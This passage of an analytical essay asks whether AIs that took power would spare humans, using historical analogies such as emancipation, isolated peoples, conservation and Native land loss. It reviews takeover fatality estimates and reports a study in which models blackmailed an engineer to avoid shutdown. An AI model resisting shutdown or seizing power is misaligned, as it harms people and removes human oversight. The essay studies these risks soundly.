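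Baker stresses the part that enslaved people played. The 1807 act came three years after Haiti won its independence, and Parliament voted for emancipation in 1833, soon after a huge revolt in Jamaica. The timing suggests that their resistance mattered, but the parliamentary reform of 1832 had also cut the number of pro-slavery members by about half. The Jamaican rebels lost, and their revolt helped emancipation partly because the colonists' reprisals shocked people in Britain. The reprisals would have made little difference to emancipation if nobody there had cared about the enslaved people.

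The 1833 act covered about 800,000 enslaved people. Parliament paid their owners £20 million in compensation, around 40% of the government's annual budget, or about £25 for each enslaved person. The enslaved people got nothing, and most had to keep working for their former owners without pay for much of the week until 1838. They gained their freedom through other people's sympathy, but the owners had allies in Parliament and got much better terms.

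Britain then spent decades pressing other countries to stop trading in slaves, and its navy seized their slave ships. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated in 1999 that the whole campaign against the trade cost Britain about 1.8% of its national income a year for sixty years, including the losses to its sugar colonies. This is probably the best evidence that moral concern can outweigh self-interest on a large scale. But millions of taxpayers and shoppers shared much of the cost. The planters, who might otherwise have blocked emancipation, also received a large payment, whereas the New Laws had offered the colonists nothing.

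### Peoples who live in isolation

Isolated peoples have even less influence than enslaved people had. They don't vote or work for outsiders, and officials often can't speak their languages. In October 2025 Survival International, which campaigns for them, counted at least 196 such groups in ten countries, most of them in the Amazon.

The Sentinelese live on North Sentinel Island, an Indian island in the Bay of Bengal. Estimates of their population range from about 50 to 200. In 1880 a British officer kidnapped six of them, and two soon fell ill and died. Indian officials began visiting with coconuts and other gifts in the 1960s but stopped in the 1990s, and India now forbids anyone to approach the island. The Sentinelese killed two fishermen in 2006 and an American missionary, John Allen Chau, in 2018, and India prosecuted none of the islanders. In March 2025 another American landed there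 and left a can of Diet Coke on the beach, and the police arrested him.

The North Sentinel islanders' arrows deter visitors but could not stop India's navy. Officials have good reason to think contact would be deadly. The Great Andamanese, who live on nearby islands, numbered several thousand when the British settled among them in 1858, and only 19 in 1961. But India also has little use for North Sentinel. On Great Nicobar, further south, it plans to build a port, an airport and a town for several hundred thousand people. The forest there is home to the Shompen, a few hundred people who mostly avoid outsiders. The government says it will protect them, but it hasn't given up the project for their sake.

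Brazil has set aside land for isolated Indigenous groups even though other people want it. Until 1987 its Indigenous agency, Funai, sought out these groups and tried to settle them, and disease often killed half or more of a group within a few years. The Panará numbered several hundred when agents made contact in 1973, and 79 two years later. Agents who had watched this happen persuaded Funai to leave such groups alone unless they were in danger. Funai now has records of 114 isolated groups and has confirmed nearly 30 of them. It also kept about 8,000 hectares of forest closed for one man, who died in 2022 and was the last survivor of a people whom gunmen had attacked for their land.

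This protection weakens when a government has other priorities or can't police the forest. Funai lost staff and money under President Jair Bolsonaro. In 2022 illegal fishermen murdered the journalist Dom Phillips and Bruno Pereira, who had run Funai's programme for isolated peoples. In September 2025 a Peruvian government commission rejected a proposed reserve of more than a million hectares for isolated peoples. That December, Brazil's Senate voted for a constitutional amendment that would limit Indigenous land claims to places a group occupied in October 1988. An isolated group could hardly go to court to prove where it lived then. Survival International says that logging threatens almost two-thirds of isolated groups, and that half of them could disappear within ten years. As a campaign group it has a reason to stress the danger, but the past death rates make its forecast believable.

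### How little it would cost to spare people

An AI that cared about people only slightly might still spare them, because doing so would take so few of its resources. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, bases this argument on how people behave. He thinks people would use far more than a millionth of their resources on what weaker creatures want, even creatures they also harm, such as cows. Humans are the only example we have of highly intelligent minds, so he finds it strange to be confident that AIs would care a million times less. AIs also learn from human writing, and developers train them to treat people well. Christiano still thinks an AI takeover would have about a 50% chance of killing billions of people.

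In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt thinks that an AI with all the power and no concern for people would kill them, probably as a by-product of industrial growth, for example by boiling the oceans with waste heat. Keeping people alive would probably delay that growth by less than a month. Since the AI could go on to use the resources of a vast number of stars, he estimates that it would give up well under a billionth of everything it would ever have.

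Greenblatt gives several reasons why slight concern might still not be enough. The AI might be impatient. If it valued everything it got a year later 1% less, it would lose about 0.08% of the total value by delaying its whole future by a month, which is more than 800,000 times a billionth. Several AIs might also be racing for the same resources, so that one that held back for people's sake would lose a large share to the others. In Assadi's case for property rights, people are safer with many AIs than with one, but here rivalry could mean that an AI would lose too much by sparing them. An AI might also never get round to something it cared about so little, as often happens with people and organisations.

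He guesses there is about a 70% chance that an AI that had taken over would care slightly about people, and enough to keep industrial growth from killing them. That concern would do much less to prevent deaths during the takeover, when killing people might help the AI win. He estimates that a takeover would kill about half of all people on average, with a 25% chance of extinction. John Clark Levin expects either relatively few deaths or extinction, because people would fight back as factories spread.

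### Bernard Arnault's $77

In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Eliezer Yudkowsky replies to a cruder version of the argument. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded.) Some people think AIs would leave Earth alone simply because there is so much else in the solar system. Earth intercepts only about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output, which is the area of Earth's disc divided by the area of a sphere with the radius of its orbit. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar panels could leave a gap that size and let Earth keep its sunlight.

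The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77. Arnault could easily send a stranger $77, but he has no reason to unless he wants to. Even if he gave his money away at random in sums of $77, he would run out after about two billion gifts, and there are many more than two billion things he could spend $77 on. An AI would likewise have countless things it could do with that small a share of its resources, and sparing Earth would be only one of them.

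Yudkowsky adds that an AI that did care about people would need little of the Sun's energy to look after them. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth. He also doubts that AIs would be too easygoing to want all the Sun's energy, because if OpenAI built an AI that was content with one small solar panel, the company would call it a failure and build another.

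Greenblatt agrees that an AI with no concern for people and no outside reason to spare them would let them die, so none of this refutes him. He and Yudkowsky disagree about how likely an AI is to have slight concern for people, and Yudkowsky thinks nobody knows how to train it into one. But Yudkowsky's reply does show that an AI would need some reason to spare people beyond how little it would have to give up.

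Even when the stronger side would lose little overall by sparing a weaker group, some people or AIs on the stronger side could lose a lot. The Spanish Crown would have lost little by sparing Native people, but the colonists in the Americas would have lost their livelihoods. If many AIs divided up the solar system, Earth might be a tiny part of the whole but most of one AI's share.

### Caring about people in the wrong way

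Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, argued in an exchange with Christiano that an AI might care about people and still do things to them that they would hate. There are many ways to care about a weaker creature's wishes, and only some of them leave it better off. An AI might grant people's wishes without considering whether this would ruin them, or it might prefer to change the people themselves. Soares said that if he met a young alien species, he would rather teach it about friendship than give it whatever it asked for. An AI with its own idea of what people should become could likewise use the tiny share of resources it set aside for them to change them instead of giving them what they want.

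Christiano answered that most people who tried to help a weaker species would stop if it clearly hated the help. An AI that cared in this ordinary way could avoid killing people without a perfect theory of what is good for them. The exchange made Soares somewhat more inclined to think that a misaligned AI would keep people alive, though it might alter them to suit its own tastes.

Greenblatt thinks such preferences are unlikely to cause many of the deaths. He counts it as death if an AI changes someone beyond recognition without their consent. Even without such changes, an AI that used as few resources as possible to keep people alive might do so in a way few of them would choose. It could destroy the natural world and keep people in shelters, or scan their brains and run them as computer programs, which might take about a trillionth of its resources.

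People who cared about weaker groups have often done them harm. Chau went to North Sentinel because he wanted to save the islanders' souls, and he could have given them a fatal disease. Brazil's agents brought gifts to isolated groups for decades before they decided it was kinder to stay away. They changed course because they saw the harm their help had done and were willing to give up their plans for the people they were helping.

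### Can developers train AI to care?

The stronger parties of the past got their values from their families, religions and societies, but AI developers can try to choose an AI's values. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, includes the aim of "genuine care and ethical motivation". But a model may behave well in situations like those it trained on and badly elsewhere, and no training example can reproduce the situation in which an AI actually holds power over everyone.

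Anthropic's research shows that some training carries over to situations unlike those it covered. In 2025, its researchers found that AI models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, such as by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several ways of preventing this, mostly in older Claude models. On three such tests, Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option 22% of the time on average. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations lowered this only to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, and to about 1% with more examples of that kind.

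They then tried examples in which the AI faced no temptation. A user asked for advice on a dilemma, such as whether to get round a rule for the sake of a reasonable goal, and the AI gave a careful answer in line with the constitution. These examples reduced harmful behaviour on the tests as much as the largest set of close imitations did, with about one twenty-eighth as much text. The model also did better in a separate audit of many other kinds of misbehaviour. The close imitations had improved scores on the tests but not in other audits. In another experiment, documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

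These results are encouraging, because the models seem to have learned something more general than how to pass a test. But refusing to blackmail an engineer is very different from sparing people who can no longer do anything in return. Kutasov and colleagues also found that models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they believe, which suggests they had learned to describe a character without fully adopting it. The researchers say their audits cannot rule out situations in which Claude would take catastrophic action on its own.

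Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, was less optimistic seven months later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the earlier results, since Kutasov and colleagues also found that much depends on the method, but it suggests that the successes are not yet typical. Lindsey also reports that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes it harder to tell why a model has behaved well.

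AI may help find better methods. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents designed training to reduce ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on tests the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods that 28 experienced researchers devised in up to eight hours each. But the agents could measure their progress on each problem with existing tests, and no comparable test exists for whether an AI would care about people after taking power from them.

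Good behaviour now may also be weak evidence of how later models will behave. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current language models seemed "pretty well aligned". He would probably have picked what Claude 3 Opus would want after careful reflection over what an average person would, but he was still very worried about future systems.

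The argument that an AI would give up little by sparing people requires it to care about them only slightly, which even imperfect training might produce. But the argument is about AIs that have already taken power against their developers' wishes. A reader replying to Greenblatt argued that if developers had made an AI care about people in the right way, it probably would not have taken over. He put the chance that such an AI would have any reason to care about people at no more than 10–15%, with only about 1% coming from preferences it got in training. That seems too low, because an AI could care about people doing well even if it wanted power much more. Charles V, for example, issued the New Laws to protect Indigenous people in Spain's American colonies, but he never considered giving back Mexico.

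## Conservation and what people leave to other species

Wild animals cannot bargain with people, sign treaties or go to court. Most are not useful to people, and many live on land that people want. Yet since the nineteenth century, people have set aside parks for them, banned some kinds of hunting and passed laws to prevent extinctions. This is the largest record of a far more capable party sparing others that have no power over it.

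### How much is left

Ecologists often compare animal populations by biomass, or total weight, because a simple count would treat a mouse and an elephant alike. People make up 36% of the weight of all mammals, their livestock and pets 59%, and wild mammals the remaining 5%, according to Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025). The world's dogs weigh about as much as all wild land mammals combined.

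The shares were very different in 1850. These estimates, in millions of tonnes, come from *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (Greenspoon and colleagues, 2025) and their institute's summary, *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (Weizmann Institute of Science, 2025).

| | 1850 | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Wild land mammals | 50 | 20 |
| Wild marine mammals | 130 | 40 |
| People and domesticated mammals | 200 | 1,100 |

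The figures for wild animals are rough, especially the older ones. For today's land mammals, the researchers had worldwide counts for only about 6% of species, though those species make up most of the group's weight. Critics using local population densities estimated 55 million tonnes for 158 species. Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues replied (*Reply to Santini et al*, 2024) that about 85% of this came from ten species and that the method gives implausibly large populations. Even 55 million tonnes would be only about 5% of the total.

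The total weight of land mammals has more than quadrupled since 1850, because fertiliser, fossil fuels and better crops let people produce far more food. None of the increase was in wild mammals, whose total weight fell substantially. A very productive AI economy would therefore not automatically leave more for people.

But few of these species have gone extinct. The total weight of marine mammals fell by about 70%, while only about 2% of their species died out.

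### Reserves

The oldest method of conservation is to draw a boundary and restrict what people may do inside it. In August 2026, protected and conserved areas covered 18.45% of the world's land and inland waters and 10.03% of the sea, according to Protected Planet's *Discover the world's protected and conserved areas*. Governments have agreed to reach 30% of each by 2030. They had promised to protect 10% of the sea by 2020, but reached that level six years late.

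Many of these areas get little protection in practice. *World reaches milestone for nature* (2026), from the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), cites a 2024 finding that only 1.3% of the ocean lay in protected areas where anyone had assessed and reported how well the management worked. Protected areas cover just 1.66% of the high seas, which no country controls.

Governments also tend to protect land that nobody else wants much. Joppa and Pfaff (2009) compared 147 countries and found that most put their reserves on higher, steeper and more remote land than average. Before the US Congress created Yellowstone National Park in 1872, supporters assured members that the area was too high and cold for farming. In 1913, Congress let San Francisco flood a valley inside Yosemite National Park because the city wanted the water.

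### The whaling ban

Whalers killed nearly three million whales in the twentieth century. The whaling countries set up the International Whaling Commission in 1946 to keep the industry going, but for decades the commission allowed them to catch whales faster than the whales could reproduce.

In 1973 the mathematician Colin Clark showed why even a single owner of all the whales might not act like Olson's stationary bandit and spare enough to hunt in later years. Suppose 1,000 whales increase by 5% a year. The owner could kill 50 a year forever. But killing them all at once and investing the money at 10% would bring in the value of 100 whales a year, assuming that the price holds up and the last whales are as easy to catch as the first. However patient the owner is, a slow-growing population is a poor investment if the money could grow faster elsewhere.

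In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to set all commercial catch limits at zero from 1986. By then whales were scarce, other oils had replaced whale oil, and most countries had already stopped hunting. Norway objected, as the rules allowed, and still hunts minke whales. Japan also objected, but withdrew its objection after the United States threatened its access to American fishing grounds. It kept killing whales under an exemption for research, then left the commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling.

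The whaling ban helped. The number of humpback whales in the western South Atlantic has grown from a few hundred to about 25,000, close to what it was before whaling. Antarctic blue whales are still far below their number before whaling. The countries that stopped whaling mostly had little left to gain from it, and they stopped only after killing most of the whales.

### The US Endangered Species Act

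The United States has one of the strongest laws against extinction, the Endangered Species Act of 1973. It protects species that the government has listed as in danger. Federal agencies must make sure their projects are unlikely to wipe out a listed species or destroy habitat designated as critical. Nobody may "take" a listed animal, which includes harming, hunting, killing or trapping it. Landowners and companies can get permits for harm they do not intend but cannot avoid.

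From 1975, regulations under the Endangered Species Act counted destroying an animal's habitat as harming it, and a 1981 revision clarified that the destruction had to actually kill or injure wildlife. The Supreme Court upheld this definition in 1995. In July 2026 the government withdrew it, effective 14 September. The Federal Register's *Rescinding the Definition of "Harm" Under the Endangered Species Act* (2026) adopts the view of the judges who dissented in 1995, that a "take", which the Act prohibits, has to be a deliberate act against a particular animal.

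The head of the Fish and Wildlife Service then told his staff that injuring an animal, however seriously, is not a "take" unless the person intended to harm it. Fortozo (2026) reports in *DOJ defends rule rescinding 'harm' definition* that environmental groups and a coalition of 21 attorneys general have sued. Ranchers had long complained that the old definition made ordinary work, such as repairing fences and managing pasture, harder. In October the Justice Department asked judges to rule for the government in the first four cases.

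In *Extinction Is Forever, Intentional or Not*, an article for a campaign group that opposes the change, Bittel (2026) points out that filling in a pond kills off its fish as surely as spearing them does. The limits on federal projects still apply, so animals on private land lose the most. People would have a similar problem if they taught AIs never to kill a person on purpose but set no limit on what AIs could do to farmland, water or the atmosphere.

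The US government can exempt projects from the Endangered Species Act. In 1978 the Supreme Court stopped a nearly finished dam because it threatened the snail darter, a small fish. Congress responded by creating a committee of senior officials that could grant exemptions. The committee refused to exempt that dam, so Congress exempted it directly in 1979. Before 2026, the committee had granted only two exemptions.

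On 31 March 2026 the Endangered Species Committee exempted all oil and gas activity in the Gulf of Mexico. Rice's whale lives only there, and government biologists think about 50 remain (Brown, 2026, *Trump's Endangered Species Committee exempts oil and gas drilling in the Gulf*). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had asked for the exemption during a war with Iran that had pushed up oil prices. According to the committee's order (Endangered Species Committee, 2026), the Endangered Species Act requires an exemption whenever the Defense Secretary finds one necessary for national security. The committee therefore did not apply the tests it normally uses to weigh a project against a species. Companies must still take the precautions already in the drilling programme.

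Farah (2026) reports in *Court dismisses lawsuit over Gulf oil and gas analysis* that in June a judge dismissed a lawsuit over the government's analysis of the drilling because the exemption had made it moot. A strong law protected the whales, and people were willing to sue for them, but one official's finding was enough to remove that protection.

### Paying the neighbours

People who live beside a reserve often lose land to it and crops to its animals. Mountain gorilla tourism is meant to make a living gorilla worth more to them than the forest would be as farmland. Rwanda charges foreign visitors $1,500 for an hour with a gorilla family and spends 10% of its park revenue on nearby communities.

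Mountain gorillas live in the forests of the Virunga mountains and of Bwindi in Uganda. The Virunga population grew from about 250 in 1981 to 604 in 2016. Some of the Virunga gorillas were accustomed to people, and guards followed them daily and vets treated them. Robbins and colleagues (2011) found that the number of these gorillas grew by about 4% a year over four decades, while the number of others declined slightly. Grauer's gorillas, a closely related subspecies in eastern Congo, have few tourists and live among armed groups and miners. Their number has fallen by more than half since the 1990s.

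Mountain gorillas are in a strong position by Jha's conditions for lasting peace, since nobody else can supply what they supply. But they depend on tourists continuing to come, and the pandemic stopped most visits in 2020. People also decide who gets the money from tourism. When Uganda made Bwindi a national park in 1991, it evicted the Batwa, who had lived by hunting and gathering in the forest. They received little or no compensation, and many became landless labourers. In 2021 Uganda's Constitutional Court held that the state owed them redress, but the government appealed.

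American officials had similarly driven Native people out of Yellowstone in the 1870s. A stronger party can care a great deal about some of those in its power and treat others as intruders. An AI that valued life on Earth in general might see people mainly as a threat to it.

### Does conservation work?

*The Positive Impact of Conservation Action* (Langhammer, Bull and colleagues, 2024) combined 186 studies that compared what happened with conservation to what happened, or probably would have happened, without it. The studies contained 665 trials, each tracking one measure, such as the population of a particular species.

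| Result of conservation, compared with doing nothing | Share of trials |
|---|---|
| Nature improved, and did better | 45.4% |
| Nature declined, but more slowly | 20.6% |
| No difference | 1.8% |
| Nature improved, but less | 11.6% |
| Nature declined, and did worse | 20.6% |

Conservation helped in about two-thirds of trials. Some failures came from poor enforcement and others from side effects, such as when weedkiller meant for invasive plants also harmed native ones. Half the studies came from western Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand, and half the datasets covered less than five years. Projects that scientists choose to measure may also be better run than those they don't.

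Conservation has clearly prevented some extinctions. Bolam and colleagues asked experts which bird and mammal species would have died out between 1993 and 2020 without help. They estimated that conservation saved 28 to 48 species, while 15 were lost. Without it, 2.9 to 4.2 times as many would have died out. *Biocultural aspects of species extinctions* says this estimate is almost certainly too low, because the experts counted only clear cases.

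Greenwald, Suckling and colleagues (2019) estimated in *Extinction and the U.S. Endangered Species Act* that the Act had prevented about 291 extinctions. They work for a group that campaigns for the Act, and the figure depends on how many species one assumes would have died out without protection. Their count of failures is more reliable. They found 26 species that had become extinct or possibly extinct after gaining protection, and 71 more that nobody had seen since before they were protected, so protecting species too late was a bigger problem than failing to save them once they were protected.

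The losses continue. Nearly 700 vertebrate species have died out, at least in the wild, in about 520 years, according to *Circling the drain*. IUCN reports that 61% of bird species are declining, up from 44% in 2016. Some species, such as the green sea turtle, have recovered well, but *Past conservation efforts reveal which actions lead to positive outcomes for species* finds few signs of full recovery overall. *Global Patterns and Drivers of Avian Extinctions* notes that a growing number of birds survive only with constant attention and money. They would be in danger again if people lost interest.

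Langhammer and colleagues estimate that the world spends more than $121 billion a year on conservation, roughly a thousandth of world output. That share is about a thousand times what Christiano's argument from small costs requires, but it has not stopped the decline of other species.

### Species and individuals

Conservationists usually protect a species or a habitat, and they will kill, move or breed individual animals to do so. By 1987 only 27 California condors were left, and biologists captured every remaining wild one for a breeding programme. There are now more than 500. In 2024 the US government approved a plan to shoot up to about 450,000 barred owls over thirty years, because they crowd out the rarer northern spotted owl. Langhammer and colleagues found that controlling invasive and other problem species, which often means killing animals, had the largest benefits among the main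 types of conservation they compared. Its average effect was about five times that of protected areas.

Farm animals show the same difference more clearly. Cattle and chickens are in no danger of extinction, because people want meat, milk and eggs. But a chicken bred for meat usually lives about six weeks. Being useful to people has kept these species numerous without giving the individual animals long or good lives.

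An AI whose only goal was to prevent human extinction could do it with very few people. A well-managed population of ten thousand might be enough, or about one person in every 800,000 alive today. The AI might also choose who had children, as zoos choose which rare animals breed. "Humanity survives" could describe both this outcome and one in which everybody lives.

### Which species get help

Conservation money goes mostly to animals that people like or use. Guénard and colleagues (2025) examined about 14,600 projects over 25 years. They found that 83% of the money went to vertebrates and only about 6% of threatened species received any. In the United States, around half of government spending on endangered species goes to salmon and steelhead trout, which people also catch and eat. The Endangered Species Act excludes insect pests if protecting them would pose an overwhelming risk to people.

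Even extreme rarity does not guarantee help. *Inevitable fates?* examined 141 bird and mammal species that had fallen below 50 in the wild at some point since 1950. Conservationists had done something for 80 of them, but only 51 had received direct help such as captive breeding or predator control.

People might do well by this standard if AIs found them interesting, perhaps as their makers or as the source of the language AIs learned from. But that interest might not last, and it might extend to only some people. Unlike animals, which can't change what people find appealing, people could at least try to influence what AIs value.

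### A forest and a river with guardians

New Zealand protects some places in a way that does not depend on anyone owning them. Te Urewera, a large forest in the North Island, is the homeland of the Tūhoe people. The government made much of it a national park in 1954. Tūhoe wanted it back, but the government refused to give them ownership. A 2014 act made the forest a legal person that owns itself, with a board that makes decisions on its behalf. Tūhoe now appoint six of the board's nine members, and the government appoints three.

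A 2017 act made the Whanganui River, from the mountains to the sea, a legal person too. Two guardians speak for it, one chosen by the government and one by the Māori tribes with interests in the river. They can go to court in its name, so nobody has to prove that damage to the river also injured a human owner. But the act left existing private rights in place, and a hydroelectric scheme still diverts water from the river's upper tributaries.

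Both acts settled disputes between peoples. Māori had pressed the claims for generations, and the forest and the river probably would not have gained this status without those claims. In 2017 an Indian court declared the Ganges and Yamuna legal persons and named state officials as their guardians. The state government appealed, asking among other things who would pay if the rivers flooded, and the Supreme Court suspended the ruling within months.

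Guardians can also disagree about what a place needs. In 2022 Tūhoe's governing body began burning old hikers' huts in Te Urewera, and a Tūhoe man went to court to stop it. In such a dispute, people under AI guardians could say what they wanted, which a forest can't do. But they would still depend on who appointed the guardians and whether the strongest AIs accepted the guardians' decisions.

### The gorilla problem

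Gorillas and humans had common ancestors around ten million years ago. Humans became far more intelligent, and the survival of gorillas now depends on what humans decide. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell uses this to introduce the "gorilla problem", the question of whether people can keep their supremacy and autonomy alongside machines much more intelligent than they are. People harmed gorillas by clearing forest for farms, hunting for meat and setting antelope snares that also caught gorillas, though few ever set out to destroy them.

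Mountain gorillas show that a weaker group can survive under a stronger one, and even grow in number. They have food and some medical care, and mostly run their own social lives. But their two forests cover only about 800 square kilometres and are surrounded by farms and villages, so they have almost nowhere else to go. They own nothing and have no say in the size of the protected area, which Rwanda or Uganda could reduce.

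People in a comparable reserve might be healthy and much richer than now, but they would have lost nearly all their influence over the future, which Kulveit and colleagues would count as an enormous loss. They might also lose freedom in private matters. Some South African reserves give elephants contraceptives because the land can feed only so many, and an AI that set aside a fixed area for people might limit births for the same reason.

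Unlike gorillas, people can explain what they want, so an AI that cared about them would be less likely to harm them through ignorance, as people have harmed many animals. People can also make and keep agreements, which matters if AIs still want something from them. But the Batwa could tell officials exactly what the forest meant to them, and they still lost their homes there, while the gorillas stayed.

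A more important difference is that people are building the AIs. Gorillas' ancestors had no influence over what humans would value, whereas developers can train AI systems, test them and decide not to build more capable ones. This advantage is limited because developers shape an AI's values only indirectly. Training adjusts a vast number of internal settings until the AI behaves well on the training examples, which does not guarantee that it will behave well elsewhere. People also have the best chance of changing an AI's values before it holds power. After that, they might have to persuade it to let them correct its values, and an AI that did not already care what they wanted would have little reason to agree.

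## How rights lose their content while staying on paper

When the US government withdrew its definition of "harm" in 2026, the Endangered Species Act stayed in force but protected animals from fewer threats. Native Americans after 1887 and Māori after 1865 lost much more in a similar way. They had legal rights to their land but lost most of it through sales, taxes and court orders that officials treated as lawful.

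### Allotment in the United States

In the 1880s most tribes held their reservations in common, so members could use the land but not sell it to outsiders. Reformers thought private farms would make Native people live like other Americans, and settlers wanted more land. The General Allotment Act of 1887, or Dawes Act, let the president divide a reservation into private plots called allotments, usually 160 acres for the head of a family and less for everyone else.

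The remaining land was "surplus", which the government could buy from the tribe and sell to settlers. The act required the tribe's consent, but after the *Lone Wolf* ruling of 1903 Congress no longer needed it. According to the Indian Land Tenure Foundation's *Land Tenure History*, officials often classed the most productive land as surplus, and tribes lost 60 million acres this way.

For 25 years the government would hold the legal title to the plots in trust, and the owner could not sell the land or lose it for unpaid tax. Congress then weakened this protection. From 1902 heirs could sell a dead owner's plot, and a single "competent" heir could demand the sale of all of it. From 1906 the Secretary of the Interior could end the trust early for anyone he considered competent, by issuing a fee patent, a document granting full ownership. From 1908 he could also sell a dead owner's land if he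 considered the heirs incompetent.

Full ownership made the land taxable, and many owners had little cash. In *I Didn’t Know That a Patent Was a Dangerous Thing*, McMillen (2025) quotes Tsomah, a Kiowa woman who had not wanted her patent and sold her land because she couldn't pay the tax and her other debts. Many owners mortgaged their land to pay the tax, then fell behind on the mortgage. One government agent said in 1912 that asking for a fee patent was itself a sign of incompetence, since owners could use the land just as well without one.

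Between 1906 and 1920 officials issued more than 32,000 fee patents, about 10,000 of them without the owner's consent. As early as 1908 the Indian Office found that 60% of recipients had lost their land. On the Omaha reservation in Nebraska, officials gave patents to people who had protested against receiving them and to people who could not read English, and the Omaha lost 95% of their land.

Three Coeur d'Alene landowners in Idaho refused their patents and would not pay the tax. In 1923 an appeals court largely agreed with them that freedom from tax was a property right, which the government could not take away without the owner's consent. Thousands of others could have used this ruling, but the Indian Office decided that anyone who had accepted a patent and then mortgaged or sold the land had consented, and most had done so.

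Native landholdings fell from 138 million acres in 1887 to 48 million in 1934, when Congress ended allotment. Farrell and colleagues note that the loss of 90 million acres is a rough figure, and the National Library of Medicine's *1887* gives 86 million. By either figure, about two-thirds of the loss was surplus land, which tribes lost before tax or debt could affect the private plots.

### New Zealand's Native Land Court

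After the Treaty of Waitangi, only the Crown could buy Māori land. It bought about two-thirds of the country, including most of the South Island, according to Tupu.nz's *Mā te whenua e whanake ai te whānau*. Māori still controlled most of the North Island in the early 1860s, as Te Ara's *Māori land in the North Island, 1860–1939* shows. Kin groups held this land under customary rules, and several groups might have rights to garden, fish or hunt in the same place.

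Laws of 1862 and 1865 let settlers buy land directly from Māori once the new Native Land Court had decided who owned a block. Under the 1865 law, the court usually named no more than ten owners. Many of these owners expected to look after the land for their relatives, but the law let them sell it as their own. An 1873 law made the court list every owner, which gave each a separate share. Government agents could then buy shares one by one and have the court mark out the Crown's part of the block.

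One person could start a hearing by making a claim. Everyone else had to attend or risk losing their rights, because the court considered only the evidence it heard. Hearings could last for weeks in a distant town, and families went into debt for food, lodging, fees and lawyers. They also had to pay for a survey before they could get a title. If they had no cash, the surveyor's bill became a charge on the land, and they often had to sell some of it to pay.

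The government confiscated more land in the 1860s. According to Te Ara's *Loss of Māori land*, it bought large areas of Māori land between 1890 and 1920 despite Māori protests, and for much of that time it banned private sales, so it had little competition. An official return from 1911, held by the National Library of New Zealand, lists 3.7 million acres in the North Island that Māori owners had given up. The government had bought 3.2 million of these acres for about £1 million, or roughly six shillings an acre.

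| Date | Share of New Zealand in Māori ownership |
|---|---|
| 1840 | Nearly all |
| Early 1860s | About a third |
| 1891 | About a sixth |
| 1920 | About 8% |

So most of the land loss came before the court existed, and confiscation explains some of the rest. Some Māori also used the court willingly, to settle disputes or raise money. But the court put pressure even on people who wanted to keep their land, including those who had fought on the government's side.

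### What the two cases had in common

| | Allotment | Native Land Court |
|---|---|---|
| A form of ownership that settlers could buy | Private plots | Individual shares |
| Costs that owners had to meet in cash | Property tax and mortgage payments | Surveys, fees and long stays in town |
| Decisions in institutions the owners did not run | Congress and the Indian Office | A settler parliament and judges the government appointed |
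| Officials who held assets in trust | The federal government held title to the plots and collected rent | The Public Trustee leased Māori reserves in Taranaki to settlers, who could renew forever |

These conditions did more damage together than they would have separately. Settlers also had private titles and tax bills, but they could borrow more easily and vote for the people who set the taxes. A Native family could lose a farm over a small bill, because land that fed them might bring in almost no money.

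Trusteeship kept the land from buyers but left its owners dependent on officials. In 1996 Elouise Cobell, a Blackfeet banker, sued the US government because it could not account for the rent and royalties it had collected for Native landowners over more than a century. In 2009 the government agreed to settle the case for $3.4 billion.

### Land that owners could not sell

The Cherokee and Creek nations had made it a crime for a leader to sell land without their national council's permission, and they executed some who did. After their removal west, members could trade the right to use land with each other but not with outsiders. ICT, a Native American news outlet, reports that such rules still supported self-sufficient economies in the 1880s. The Dawes Act exempted these nations, but during the 1890s Congress forced allotment on them too. The nations' laws could keep their own members from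 selling land, but Congress could still change the rules.

A ban on sales worked better once Congress itself supported it. In 1934 Congress indefinitely extended the trusts that still covered Native land, and the loss of land largely stopped. The United States now holds about 56 million acres in trust for tribes and individuals. In New Zealand, a 1993 law generally requires the owners of three-quarters of the shares in a block of Māori land to agree before anyone can sell it. The Native Land Court, now called the Māori Land Court, has a duty to help owners keep their land.

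These protections have drawbacks. In *Property Rights without Transfer Rights*, Dippel, Frye and Leonard (2020) used satellite images to compare trust plots with neighbouring plots that Native families had received with full title. The land that owners could sell was used more intensively. Lenders won't accept land as security if they can't sell it, so owners of trust land find it harder to borrow and invest.

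Inheritance makes this worse. If each owner leaves a share to four children, a 160-acre plot has 64 owners after three generations, with the equivalent of 2.5 acres each. *The Costs of 'Tenancy in Common'* (Dippel, Frye and Leonard, 2019) explains that the heirs must agree almost unanimously before they can sell the land or change its use. This requirement makes it hard to take the land from the heirs, but it also makes it hard for them to farm it.

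### Gradual disempowerment

People as a whole could lose influence through a similar series of ordinary decisions. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues distinguish the influence people use deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, from the influence they have simply because they are needed. The second kind is easy to overlook because every society so far has needed its people.

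Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI replaced them, a government could ignore its citizens with less risk, as in the intelligence curse. Elections might continue, but politicians would ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. Voters would find it harder to judge the results.

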